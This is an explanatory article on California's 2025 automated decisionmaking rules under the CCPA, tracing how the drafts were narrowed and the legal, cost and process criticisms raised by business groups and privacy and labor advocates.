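# Criticism of California's automated decisionmaking rules from business groups and privacy advocates

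## What the rules require and how they were narrowed

California's automated decisionmaking rules govern how businesses may use software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which now also calls itself CalPrivacy, adopted them in July 2025 under the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The final rules define their central term, automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), as technology that processes personal information to replace, or substantially replace, human decisionmaking.

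Business groups objected that the rules cost too much and that the agency had exceeded its powers. Privacy, consumer and labor groups objected that the agency had weakened one draft after another until the rules protected few people. Both sides often argued about the same sentences, especially the definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which the agency rewrote more than once between 2023 and 2025.

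### The mandate from Proposition 24

More than 629,000 voters signed petitions to put a privacy measure on California's 2018 ballot, and the legislature responded by passing the state's privacy law, the CCPA, according to the findings in *Proposition 24*. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, financed that campaign. In 2020 he backed Proposition 24, which amended the CCPA and created the CPPA. Voters approved it with 56.23 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*.

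Proposition 24 dealt with automated decisions in one short passage, now section 1798.185(a)(15) of the Civil Code. A February 2025 letter among the public comments released by the CPPA (2025) quotes it. The passage required the agency to write rules on people's "access and opt-out rights" when businesses use automated decisionmaking technology, expressly including profiling. Businesses answering an access request would have to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". A neighboring paragraph required the agency to make businesses submit regular risk assessments, in which they weigh the privacy risks of a data practice against its benefits.

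The statutory definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), define "profiling" as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by predicting performance at work, but they do not define the key term, automated decisionmaking technology. The passage on access and opt-out does not settle whether software that only advises a human decisionmaker counts, or which decisions matter enough to regulate, so the agency had to answer both questions.

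### Who wrote the rules

A five-member board governs the agency under Proposition 24. The governor, the attorney general and other state officials appoint its members, according to *California's Proposition 24* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that later criticized the rules. Jennifer Urban, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the board during the rulemaking. She ran its meetings and often spoke for it, but had only one of the five votes.

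Agency staff drafted the regulations, and the board gave directions and voted on the results. Two early board members, Lydia de la Torre and Vinhcent Le, formed a subcommittee that shaped the first ADMT text. Mactaggart later joined the board and voted on how the agency carried out a measure he had promoted. Tom Kemp, a technology entrepreneur, became executive director in 2025. He heads the staff but has no vote on the board. He had earlier worked on the Delete Act, a California law that lets residents ask all registered data brokers at once to erase their information.

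### What a business must do

Suppose a retail chain uses software to score every résumé and reject everyone below a cutoff. No recruiter looks at the rejected applications. A woman in Fresno applies for a cashier job and scores below the cutoff.

The CCPA protects her because it defines a consumer as any California resident, including job applicants and employees. It applies to the chain if the chain is a for-profit company that does business in the state and meets a size test, such as annual revenue above $25 million, a figure the state adjusts for inflation. For the ADMT duties to apply, the software must also count as ADMT and the chain must use it for a "significant decision". The CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) limit significant decisions to those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or contracting opportunities,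 compensation, or healthcare. This includes hiring, but the regulations expressly exclude advertising.

Her first protection is the pre-use notice, which the chain must present prominently when or before it collects the information the software will use. The chain must explain in plain language the tool's specific purpose, which categories of personal information affect its output, and how that output leads to a decision. It must also tell her about her rights and what happens to applicants who opt out. It may include all this in the general privacy notice it already gives when collecting data, and it may leave out trade secrets and details that would compromise security.

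By default, the applicant can also opt out of ADMT, and the chain must then decide on her application some other way. If she opts out before the software has run, the chain must not run it on her information. If she opts out afterward, the chain must stop using it on her information within 15 business days.

An employer has two ways to avoid offering an opt-out in hiring. It can let applicants appeal to a human reviewer who understands the software's output, considers any information the applicant submits, and has the authority to overturn the decision. It can also rely on a separate exception for hiring and admissions. That exception applies if the employer uses the tool solely to assess how well the person would perform at work, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that qualifies does not have to offer an appeal either, but its pre-use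 notice must identify the exception.

Once the chain has rejected her, she can ask for an explanation, even if an opt-out exception applies. After verifying her identity, the chain must tell her why it used the software, how the software processed her information to produce its output, and what part the output played in the decision. If a person played a minor role that didn't qualify as human involvement, the explanation may cover that too. The allowances for trade secrets and security also apply. The chain has to explain only if she asks, and the agency deleted an earlier requirement that businesses notify people of adverse significant decisions, according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

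The remaining duty is a risk assessment, which the applicant will probably never see. A business must complete it before it starts using ADMT for significant decisions. The retail chain must document the tool's logic, assumptions and limitations, and how the company will use the output. It must also identify the benefits, the harms to privacy and any safeguards. Someone with a say in whether to go ahead must review and approve the assessment, and the chain must revisit it at least every three years. The stated goal, which the agency took from the statute, is "restricting or prohibiting" processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits.

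A business that conducts assessments in a given year must send the agency summary information about them by the following April 1, and an executive must attest to it under penalty of perjury. The first reports, covering 2026 and 2027, are due on April 1, 2028. The business has to submit the full assessment only if the agency or the attorney general asks for it, and then has 30 days to do so.

Businesses must also conduct risk assessments in some situations where the other ADMT duties do not apply. These include selling personal information and using automated processing to infer an applicant's aptitude or reliability from systematic observation, whether or not a human makes the final hiring decision.

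### From the first draft to the final text

The earliest version was much broader. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act* dates the first published ADMT draft to November 27, 2023. That draft's definition, quoted in MultiState's *California Proposes New Rules for AI Automated Decision Making*, covered any software that used personal information to "facilitate human decision making". The draft that the CPPA (2024) board considered in March 2024 added "substantially" but still covered a score that a human reviewer used as "a primary factor" in a significant decision.

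On November 8, 2024, the board voted 4-1 to begin formal rulemaking, in which an agency must publish its proposal and answer public comments. Mactaggart cast the only vote against. Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reported that he and many commenters argued the proposal went beyond the CCPA's intent, especially in its treatment of behavioral advertising. Urban replied that formal rulemaking would let staff address the critics' concerns and revise the text. The agency opened the comment period on November 22 and later extended it to February 19, 2025, because of the Los Angeles wildfires.

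In April 2025 the board directed staff to narrow the rules. Staff presented a revised text on May 1, and the agency published it for comment on May 9.

| Date | Step | What changed in the text |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Agency publishes first ADMT draft | ADMT includes software that helps a human decide |
| March 2024 | Board considers a revised draft | Software must "substantially facilitate" the human decision |
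| November 2024 | Board votes 4-1 to open formal rulemaking; comments begin | Duties cover significant decisions, extensive profiling and ADMT training |
| April 2025 | Board directs staff to narrow the rules | No new text yet |
| May 2025 | Agency publishes revised text | ADMT must replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking; duties cover significant decisions only |
| July 24, 2025 | Board adopts the rules 5-0 | No further substantive changes |
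| September 22, 2025 | Office of Administrative Law approves the rules | Text becomes final |
| January 1, 2026 | Rules take effect | Risk assessment duties begin |
| January 1, 2027 | ADMT duties begin | Notice, opt-out or appeal, and access |

The most important edit in May 2025 was to the definition of ADMT. The old and new versions both begin with "any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to", but differ in what follows. Charfoos, Reed and Favagehi (2025) compared the two versions shortly after the board meeting in *CPPA Proposes Amendments to Draft Regulations on ADMTs*. The CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations*, which staff prepared in October 2024, explains "substantially facilitate".

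| | 2024 text | Text of May 2025, adopted in July |
|---|---|---|
| Words after the shared opening | "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking" | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" |
| Meaning of the "substantially" phrase | Using the output as "a key factor" in a human's decision | Using the output "to make a decision without human involvement" |
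| Kinds of technology named | Software, including machine learning, statistics and artificial intelligence | None |

Under the adopted text, the retail chain can avoid the ADMT duties by having a recruiter make the final decision, provided the recruiter knows how to interpret the score, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. The 2024 text would still have imposed those duties if the score was a key factor in the recruiter's decision.

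In its final statement of reasons, the CPPA said it changed the definition "to focus on a higher-risk use of ADMT at this time". It cited comments asking for closer alignment with other jurisdictions and the need to simplify implementation for businesses. It also reserved the option to revisit the definition in a later rulemaking.

The agency also narrowed the range of regulated activities. Under the 2024 proposal, a business also had to give people notice, an opt-out and access when it used ADMT for "extensive profiling". That category covered profiling of workers and students, systematic observation of people in public places, and profiling for behavioral advertising. Training ADMT on personal information could create duties too. The May revision removed all of these from the ADMT article, although some workplace, educational and training uses still require a risk assessment. It also removed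 insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, and limited the work-assignment provision to employees, excluding independent contractors.

The rules no longer mention artificial intelligence. Staff considered the references unnecessary because the rules can apply to personal information that AI systems process whether or not they mention AI.

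The agency reduced the requirements for risk assessments. Businesses no longer had to send the agency an abridged version of each assessment. They also no longer had to document certain evaluations of ADMT and the policies and training meant to ensure that it works and does not discriminate. The final text lists such policies and training only as safeguards that a business may consider.

The second comment period closed on June 2, and the agency made no further substantive changes. The board adopted the package on July 24, with Urban, Mactaggart, Drew Liebert, Brandie Nonnecke and Jeffrey Worthe voting in favor. Mactaggart had opposed the 2024 proposal, but IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that he urged his colleagues to move forward and reminded them that "nothing is written in stone".

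The California Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations before they can take effect, approved the rules on September 22, 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). In the CPPA's announcement the next day, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), Urban said Californians would still have the country's strongest privacy protections under rules "responsive to the realities of business implementation".

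## Whether the agency exceeded its legal mandate or fell short of it

Proposition 24 gave the agency one short passage on automated decisions, and most of the legal objections concern how much that passage allows. The fullest argument that the agency overreached is CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a comment that the California Chamber of Commerce filed on February 18, 2025. It criticized the broad 2024 draft, and three months later the agency dropped several of the provisions at issue. Privacy groups then argued that the agency had narrowed the rules so much that it was no longer doing what the statute required.

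### Access and opt-out rights

Neither side disputes that an agency has only the powers a statute gives it, and the overreach argument starts from that rule. California courts strike down regulations that "alter or amend the statute or enlarge or impair its scope", a phrase CalChamber took from a 2023 appeals court decision.

CalChamber then argued that the ADMT passage lets the agency explain how existing CCPA rights apply when a business uses ADMT, but does not let it create a separate right to refuse ADMT. The CCPA already allowed people to opt out of the sale of their data and of its sharing for "cross-context behavioral advertising", which targets ads using a person's activity on other companies' sites. It also let them limit the use of sensitive information.

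Contrary to this reading, voters seem to have approved new rights. The passage, as the parties quote it, refers to "access and opt-out rights" without limiting them to "existing" ones. If it covered only the older opt-outs, it would add little, since people can already stop the sale of their data whether or not software is involved. It also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", which is more than a copy of the data a company holds.

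CalChamber did not fully hold to the narrow reading either. It accepted an opt-out where ADMT both makes a significant decision without human involvement and creates a significant privacy risk. The rules adopted in July 2025 are similar but don't require separate proof of privacy risk in each case.

The agency also relies on broader powers. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers comments on the May 2025 text, staff cited two provisions that allow further regulations to advance the CCPA's purposes. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) defended the agency on the same ground, quoting a joint letter with the ACLU of Northern California. The groups pointed out that the statute's list of rulemaking topics begins with "including, but not limited to", and that Proposition 24's purposes include giving people control over how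 businesses use their information. CalChamber could cite other purposes in Proposition 24, such as considering the effect on business and making the law compatible with other jurisdictions' privacy laws.

A narrower dispute concerns the word "automated". CalChamber argued that a decision a human can overturn is by definition not automated. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that its mandate is not limited to "solely" automated decisions. Mactaggart, who helped write Proposition 24, inadvertently supported the agency. According to the agency's transcript of the April 4, 2025 board meeting (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025), he said the drafters had taken the ADMT language from the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, but had deliberately left out "solely" because "we didn't want that huge loophole in the law". He said he now wished they had kept the word.

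### Artificial intelligence

CalChamber also accused the agency of turning a privacy law into a general AI law. It counted more than 45 pages of ADMT rules on subjects such as bias, explainability and model training, and compared the required documentation to what the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI Act require. It added that the legislature considered similar requirements in 2024 but did not enact them. One failed bill, AB 2930, would have required impact assessments for automated decisions, and lawmakers had removed a provision for state bodies to send reports to the CPPA.

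Fourteen assemblymembers and four senators made the same complaint a day later in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (Members of the California Legislature, 2025). They wrote that the CPPA had no authority "to regulate any AI (generative or otherwise)" under Proposition 24 or any other law, and asked the board to scale the rules back to the specific issue in the statute. They also rejected what they described as board member Drew Liebert's suggestion that the legislature was incapable of making adequate AI policy. Governor Newsom sent the board a similar warning in April.

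The letter from eighteen legislators mattered politically, but it could not amend the statute. The failure of a bill in 2024 also did not reduce the powers that voters granted the agency in 2020.

The legislators were right that Proposition 24 does not mention AI. That omission means the California Privacy Protection Agency cannot regulate AI for its own sake, but it does not exempt a lender from the privacy law for scoring applicants with a neural network instead of a simple formula. The agency took this position in its written answers, saying that the CCPA protects personal information "regardless of the particular technology at issue".

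The agency had also cited AB 1008, a 2024 law clarifying that personal information can exist inside AI systems. CalChamber answered that the law changed the definition of personal information without giving the agency new rulemaking power, and that the agency had drafted its rules before the law passed. That seems correct, though the agency hardly needs AB 1008 if its authority comes from the ADMT passage.

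At the April meeting, the board agreed to remove references to AI from the draft rules. Jeffrey Worthe asked how a measure written in 2020 could have been meant to regulate AI when it "wasn't a topic at that time". He said the term appeared 17 times in the draft and that the board should "get rid of all 18 of them". Urban objected to the term on practical grounds, saying a computer science professor had recently told a conference she attended that a regression on a spreadsheet counted as AI. She said removing the references would not greatly change the structure of the rules.

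She was largely right about the ADMT duties. One commenter feared that companies would now call their algorithms "AI" and claim an exemption, but the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the duties would still apply. However, the final risk assessment rules dropped two categories from the 2024 draft, which had required an assessment before a business used personal information to train AI capable of generating deepfakes or operating as a large language model.

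### Duties the statute does not name

The pre-use notice has a less explicit basis in the statute. CalChamber argued that a right of access only requires a business to respond when a person asks. The CCPA requires businesses to give advance notice at or before the point when they collect data, and it does not mention a special notice for ADMT. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) likewise denied that the agency had authority over pre-use notices, and warned that they could force companies to reveal trade secrets.

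The agency deleted the notice of adverse decisions, which CalChamber had attacked on the same ground, but kept the pre-use notice. The best defense of the pre-use notice is that it makes the opt-out usable, since an applicant who does not know that software will score her cannot opt out before it does. That defense relies on the agency's general power to further the statute's purposes, so the notice is more open to challenge than the opt-out or access rights, which are named in the ADMT passage.

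The U.S. Chamber of Commerce added a constitutional claim that the rules place an "undue and impermissible burden on interstate commerce". A state law can be invalid on this ground even if the state agency followed its own statute. The Chamber's comment supported the claim mainly with the rules' cost and the number of leading AI developers in California. It did not identify a provision that treats companies from other states worse than Californian ones, or estimate how much of the cost would fall outside the state.

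### The threat of lawsuits

Mactaggart brought many of these objections together on April 4. He told the board it was on notice that if it passed the rules, "we'll be sued repeatedly and by many parties", and he listed six likely challenges. A comparison with the CPPA's list of changes shows that the final text removed the provisions targeted by two of these challenges and kept, at least partly, those targeted by the other four.

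| Challenge on Mactaggart's list | What the adopted rules did |
|---|---|
| The cybersecurity audit rules dictate how to perform an audit | Kept the audits, but let auditors decide which listed components apply |
| Risk assessments compel businesses to speak, contrary to the First Amendment | Kept the assessments, but cut their contents and what businesses must submit |
| "Behavioral advertising" is a term the statute does not define | Deleted the term |
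| The ADMT rules would destroy advertising to a company's own customers | Deleted the behavioral advertising duties |
| Pre-use notices are compelled speech | Kept the notices |
| The statute's brief mention of ADMT cannot support such extensive rules | Kept the ADMT rules in narrower form |

He proposed pausing the rulemaking while staff reported on whether the rules could survive these challenges. He also warned that the rules would be "a complete gift" to those who wanted a federal law to override California's privacy law and eliminate the agency.

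Urban answered that the legal staff had considered these questions "from the very beginning". She added that dropping the ADMT rules altogether, as Worthe had suggested, would create "an entirely new form of risk" because the statute requires them.

The argument resumed near the end of the meeting, after the board had discussed a long list of cuts. Mactaggart had originally asked for a report that could be public. Liebert worried that a public report would give opponents a blueprint for litigation, and Urban said she could not vote to discuss sensitive legal advice in public. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, then asked whether the board simply wanted the options with "the least amount of litigation risk, no matter what the policy result is".

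Urban said no, and that she wanted confidential advice on the revised text, after which the board could decide how much risk to accept. She said the board's public discussion was "inviting litigation" and amounted to telling companies to "come and sue us" whether or not they had a claim "worth anything at all". She also said the existence of any litigation risk was "not the standard that I'm worried about", partly because a law this new would always carry some.

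Mactaggart replied that he had a "low appetite for risk" and that the agency should spend its limited money enforcing the rest of the privacy law. Urban restated her view that the board could not do everything possible to avoid frivolous lawsuits, which she distinguished from "meritorious" ones. Staff agreed to provide confidential advice on the revised rules, and the board did not vote on Mactaggart's motion.

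### Why behavioral advertising came out

The largest concession that day concerned advertising. The 2024 draft would have let people opt out of profiling for behavioral advertising even when a company used only what it had learned from its own customers. A grocery chain that noticed a shopper buying dog food and showed her a pet food offer in its app would have had to complete a risk assessment and let her opt out of that profiling.

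CalChamber argued that voters had already settled the matter when they passed Proposition 24. The measure created an opt-out for cross-context advertising, which excludes cases where the consumer intentionally deals with the business that receives her data. CalChamber said an agency could not extend the opt-out to advertising that the measure did not cover. It also raised the First Amendment, citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision on restrictions on how businesses use information they hold. Mactaggart cited the same case and said the drafters had written the 2020 measure "specifically to allow first-party advertising", meaning advertising by a business to its own customers.

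Some of the alarm concerned a requirement that was not in the agency's draft. Mactaggart feared that a business would need a risk assessment just to show an ad, because a person who never saw a hospital's ad might count as having been denied access to healthcare. Urban and the staff replied that the draft excluded nonpersonalized advertising, such as an ad chosen to match the page a person is reading. Worthe still wanted the text to be unambiguous about ads to a company's own customers.

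Staff recommended deleting the provision to "simplify implementation at this time". They said small businesses and industry groups had strongly objected to it, while consumer groups had supported it, particularly the opt-out. Mactaggart admitted that he had once supported it because he had confused behavioral advertising with cross-context behavioral advertising. All four members present agreed to remove it.

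Urban insisted that this "isn't a question of authority" but of how far the board wanted to use its authority for now. Her position has support in the statute, because the ADMT passage expressly includes profiling. The CCPA defines profiling to cover the analysis of a person's "personal preferences, interests" and behavior, which describes much of targeted advertising. But showing someone an ad is not obviously a "decision" about that person, and the voters' specific opt-out for cross-context advertising suggests that they meant to go no further. The text does not clearly forbid the provision, so the agency was probably allowed, but not legally required, to remove it.

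The statute also did not clearly require the agency to keep it. Urban asked staff whether profiling would still be covered, given that the statute names it. Neelofer Shaikh, an agency attorney, answered that the board would be choosing not to use its authority in this context. People kept their older right to opt out of cross-context advertising, and a business that sells or shares personal information must still assess the risks.

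EPIC objected that a company can do harm with its own data too. Advertisers use race, gender and income, or stand-ins such as ZIP codes, to decide who sees ads for jobs, housing and education. EPIC wanted such profiling to require a risk assessment whether or not the data came from another company.

### What the risk assessments lost

More broadly, EPIC argued that the May 2025 revision had weakened the risk assessments until they no longer served the statute's aim of "restricting or prohibiting" processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. The revision no longer required an assessment for some activities. The 2024 draft had covered profiling through systematic observation in any publicly accessible place, but the revision covered only "sensitive locations", such as hospitals, pharmacies, shelters, places of worship and union offices. That left out shops, streets and stadiums, where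 EPIC said businesses already use facial recognition to track people or refuse them entry.

The revision also changed the test for training, from whether the technology was "capable of being used" for certain purposes to whether the business intended to use it for them. Worthe had compared the original wording to ticketing a driver for owning a fast car. EPIC feared that companies would avoid the duty by denying any such intention. EPIC also rejected CalChamber's claim that training falls outside the agency's authority because training involves no decision about a particular person. The risk assessment provision applies when processing personal information creates a significant privacy risk, whether or not a decision is involved.

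The revision then cut what a business must examine when it does conduct an assessment.

| Required in the 2024 draft | After the May 2025 revision |
|---|---|
| How the business ensures that the data its ADMT uses is accurate, complete and representative | Deleted |
| Whether it evaluated the ADMT to check that it works as intended and does not discriminate | Deleted as a requirement; related policies and training are optional safeguards |
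| Whether the ADMT needs human involvement | Deleted |
| How far each safeguard reduces the harms identified | Deleted |
| How the business will keep track of new risks | Deleted |
| A ban on processing if the privacy risks outweigh the benefits | Replaced by a statement that this is the "goal" of an assessment |

EPIC said the last change "completely guts" the old prohibition. A business could now conclude that a practice did more harm than good and continue it. This is a serious policy loss, because an assessment with no consequences may become a formality. The legal objection is weaker, because the CPPA explained that the new wording states the goal as the CCPA does, and a regulation that repeats the statute's goal is hard to attack as a breach of it. The quality checks and testing requirements raise a similar issue. The agency could probably justify them as ways to identify privacy risks,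 but the provisions EPIC quoted do not specifically require them.

EPIC had a better textual argument about what the agency receives. The statute calls for rules requiring businesses to "submit" a risk assessment to the agency "on a regular basis", but what they routinely send under the final rules is hard to call a risk assessment. It includes only contact details, the number of assessments, the types of activity and data they covered, and an executive's attestation. The 2024 draft would have required an abridged version of the assessment explaining the purpose of the processing, the kinds of data involved and the safeguards.

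The agency can demand more, but EPIC identified a gap there as well. The revision created a "risk assessment report" that a business must produce on request. The business must consider the benefits and privacy risks of its processing, but by EPIC's reading it does not have to include that analysis in the report. Officials could then obtain the report and still not see how the business had weighed the benefits against the risks. The CCPA also requires the agency to publish a summary for the public of the risk assessments it receives, and EPIC argued that the new filings would leave it with very little to summarize.

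## Disputes over cost and over whose comments were heard

California requires an economic impact assessment when a regulation's effect will exceed $50 million in any 12-month period, and the CPPA's package far exceeded that threshold. Business groups said the agency had underestimated the costs and then disregarded their comments. Labor and privacy groups also said the agency had not listened to them, and that each draft had conceded more to business.

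### What the estimate counts

Economists from Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, a consulting firm, and California State University, Sacramento, prepared the original assessment. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the first-year cost of the whole package at $3.5 billion. The package included the ADMT rules, risk assessments, updates to older privacy regulations, and annual cybersecurity audits, which check how well a company protects personal information. CalChamber (2024) broke down the $3.5 billion in its comments on the assessment.

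| Part of the package | First-year cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.1 billion | 60% |
| ADMT notices and opt-outs | $0.8 billion | 23% |
| Updates to existing regulations | $0.4 billion | 11% |
| Risk assessments | $0.2 billion | 6% |

The ADMT rules therefore made up less than a quarter of the total that critics often cited against them.

All these costs are wages and payments to contractors for work such as programming websites and performing audits. CalChamber objected that the estimate leaves out how consumers and businesses would respond to the rules. If a lender builds an opt-out page, for example, the estimate includes the programmer's pay but not the cost of handling applications more slowly once people opt out.

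The objection is fair, but the agency also left out most of the benefits, putting a dollar value only on the reduction in cybercrime. In its summary for the state's finance department, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) said it could not find reliable information to quantify what consumers would gain from stronger privacy, more transparency and less discrimination.

As a result, the benefit total is almost no help in judging the ADMT rules. The agency credited the cybercrime savings mainly to the audits and later acknowledged that it lacked information on how much the audits and the risk assessments each contributed. Telling a job applicant why software rejected her does not prevent a data breach. Anyone who thinks the ADMT rules are worth their cost has to rely on benefits that nobody has estimated in dollars.

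### Why the totals differ

Several totals circulated during the rulemaking. They cover different periods and different drafts.

| Figure | What it measures | Period | Version of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | Cost | First year | 2024 proposal |
| $9.7 billion, or "over $10 billion" | Cost | Ten years | 2024 proposal |
| $1.2 billion | Cost | Apparently the first year | Revised rules |
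| $4.8 billion | Cost | Ten years | Revised rules |
| $192 billion | Benefit | Ten years | 2024 proposal |
| $282 billion | Benefit | Ten years | Revised rules |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) gives the exact ten-year costs from the final statement of reasons, $9.725 billion and $4.835 billion. When Kemp, the executive director, told the board on July 24, 2025 how far the cost had fallen, he used the rounder figure of "over $10 billion".

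The $1.2 billion figure makes sense only as a first-year cost. In the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) transcript of the July meeting, Kemp said costs would fall by 52 percent in the second year and by 81 percent by the tenth. If they decline steadily in between, a ten-year total of $4.8 billion implies a first-year cost of roughly $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The $1.2 billion therefore corresponds to the original first-year estimate of $3.5 billion, and the $4.8 billion to the original ten-year estimate of $9.7 billion. Comparing $3.5 billion with $4.8 billion would wrongly suggest that the revision made the rules more expensive.

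The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the official cost form for the final rules, gives one total for the whole package and no separate figure for ADMT. It estimates that the rules affect 52,326 businesses. A typical business would pay between $6,058 and $65,312 initially, then $20,431 a year. A small business could pay up to $38,225 initially, then $16,377 a year.

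CalChamber cited the small-business figures to the board and said such firms could not absorb the costs. But most covered businesses cannot be paying the typical recurring cost of $20,431 a year. If all 52,326 did, the total would be about $1.07 billion a year, more than twice the yearly average implied by the $4.8 billion. The $20,431 presumably applies to firms with the heaviest duties, such as those that must conduct audits.

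In the form, the agency compared the adopted rules with a less strict alternative that would cost $7.8 billion and bring $60.1 billion in benefits, and a stricter one that would cost $19.6 billion and bring $186 billion. The adopted rules appear to cost less than the less strict alternative and bring more benefits than the stricter one. The most likely explanation is that staff updated the estimate for the adopted rules but left the 2024 estimates for the alternatives unchanged. The mismatch supports CalChamber's complaint that the estimates had "fluctuated wildly" and its request for a new assessment.

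The two sides also quoted different parts of the employment forecast. CalChamber told the board that, by the agency's estimate, at least 98,000 Californians would lose their jobs within three years. The final form lists 92,000 jobs lost in 2028 and 358,000 created in 2037. The later gains probably depend on the projected savings from reduced cybercrime.

### TechNet's objection to the benefits

The agency narrowed the rules in 2025, yet its estimate of their benefits rose by $90 billion. Kemp said this was partly because a commenter had found a "math error" that had led the agency to underestimate benefits in the original proposal. The ten-year window had also moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, which raised the total because the projected savings grow steeply from year to year.

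TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, told the board the new figures rested on "flawed algebra". It said the agency had cut the estimated cost of cybersecurity audits by 30 percent because many companies already followed similar security frameworks, but had not made a matching cut to the estimated benefits.

Suppose 100 companies must each pay $100,000 for an audit, and each audit prevents $500,000 in cybercrime losses. Then the agency learns that 30 of the companies already do equivalent audits. For those 30, the rule adds no cost and prevents no additional cybercrime losses.

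| | Original estimate | Cut costs only | Cut costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cost | $10 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| New benefit | $50 million | $50 million | $35 million |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $5.00 | $7.14 | $5.00 |

Reducing the estimated costs but not the benefits makes the rule look better without improving it. TechNet is right if the 30 percent represents companies that already comply fully. The agency could defend reducing only the costs if each company reused some existing paperwork but still gained all the extra security from the remaining work. Kemp's explanation does not settle this, because correcting an arithmetic error is separate from deciding whether to discount the benefits. The board voted without discussing TechNet's point.

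Even so, the objection would not change the agency's conclusion, because taking 30 percent off the whole $282 billion leaves about $197 billion, still some 40 times the estimated cost.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's assumption about how fast the savings grow matters more. It originally expected $1.5 billion in cybercrime savings in the first year, which staff called conservative in the *Initial Statement of Reasons*. *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI*, a law firm's summary of the proposal, reported that the savings would reach $66.3 billion by 2036. In the final estimate, they start at $1.0 billion in 2028 and reach $111 billion in 2037, an average increase of about 69 percent a year. The last year accounts for nearly two-fifths of the total. If the savings grew by 50 percent a year from the same starting point, the ten-year benefit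 would be about $113 billion.

Urban told the July meeting that "the costs are underestimated" because they cover only what businesses spend directly, not what people lose when someone steals their information or identity. An economist would count any of those losses that the rules prevent as a benefit. Her remark therefore does not answer the claim that compliance will cost more than the agency expects, but she was right that the estimate omits much of what consumers stand to gain.

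It also omits what individuals may pay. The California Privacy Protection Agency listed the cost to them as "unknown" and noted that businesses would pass it on. In a comment the agency released, the California Association of Realtors likewise predicted that consumers would inevitably bear the costs, which it said could exceed tens of thousands of dollars per company.

### The complaint from business

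On the day the board adopted the rules, CalChamber (2025) said the board had "seemingly ignored some 400 pages of public comments". General counsel Philip Laird had told the board that the second comment round drew about 575 pages from 70 commenters. He said staff had reviewed the comments carefully and did not think further changes were necessary.

CalChamber was nearly right about the result of that round, but the California Privacy Protection Agency's written answers record one small exception. Several commenters feared that the definition of ADMT would cover all profiling, even profiling that leads to no decision. The agency disagreed, but it added words limiting the definition to profiling that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking. One comment had proposed almost the same wording.

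Over the course of the rulemaking, the agency gave business groups much of what they requested. The May text dropped AI, behavioral advertising and decisions with human involvement, as CalChamber had asked in February 2025, but kept the pre-use notice and some duties on training. CalChamber's Ronak Daylami nevertheless told the board that the spring revisions were "important but minimal changes".

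Daylami also said the agency had written "disagrees" at least 620 times, usually with a cursory explanation. Some of the agency's answers repeat the same general sentence about its authority and the purposes of the CCPA, while others address the specific proposal. For example, when a commenter wanted to exempt "search term software" used in recruiting, staff replied that the term was unclear and that such software could make a significant decision without human involvement.

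Her most serious charge was that the agency had decided the outcome in advance. It had announced that it intended to adopt the May text almost a month before comments closed. But an agency that publishes a revised proposal normally intends to adopt it unless it changes its mind after reading the comments, so the announcement is weak evidence that the outcome was already decided.

She also asked why the agency could not redo the economic assessment in the almost four months left before its deadline to submit the rules. Mactaggart had already said he was voting that day because voters had passed Proposition 24 in 2020 and the board should "remove a lot of uncertainty". Laird noted that the agency had allowed 24 days for the second round of comments, when the law required only 15.

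### The complaint from labor and civil society

Annette Bernhardt, who directs the technology and work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, spoke for a coalition of 70 labor and civil society groups. She said the agency had adopted none of the recommendations in the coalition's January 2025 letter, and that the text also left out the principles in its February 2024 letter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the same complaint.

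The California Privacy Protection Agency's own explanations support her account of the direction of change. In fourteen pages of its *Final Statement of Reasons* on risk assessments and ADMT, staff cited the need to "simplify implementation" about twenty times. They credited public comments for several concessions to business, including extra time to comply and permission to combine notices.

At least one change added to what businesses must disclose, by requiring the pre-use notice to explain what happens to people who opt out. Staff said they made this change because commenters had suggested it, but they did not name the commenters, so it is unclear whether the coalition had asked for it. The agency also rejected business requests for further cuts in the second round, but keeping a provision is different from adopting a recommendation. Bernhardt's "none" may be slightly too strong, but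 the coalition clearly had far less effect on the text than CalChamber did.

Critics were also frustrated by how officials described them. Mactaggart had said that concerns in the comments were sometimes "overblown", and Laird agreed that many showed a misunderstanding of the rules. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, an advocacy group focused on technology and economic inequality, replied that people with PhDs, lawyers and affected workers on her side had all reviewed the text. She said their concerns came from watching companies use similar loopholes elsewhere.

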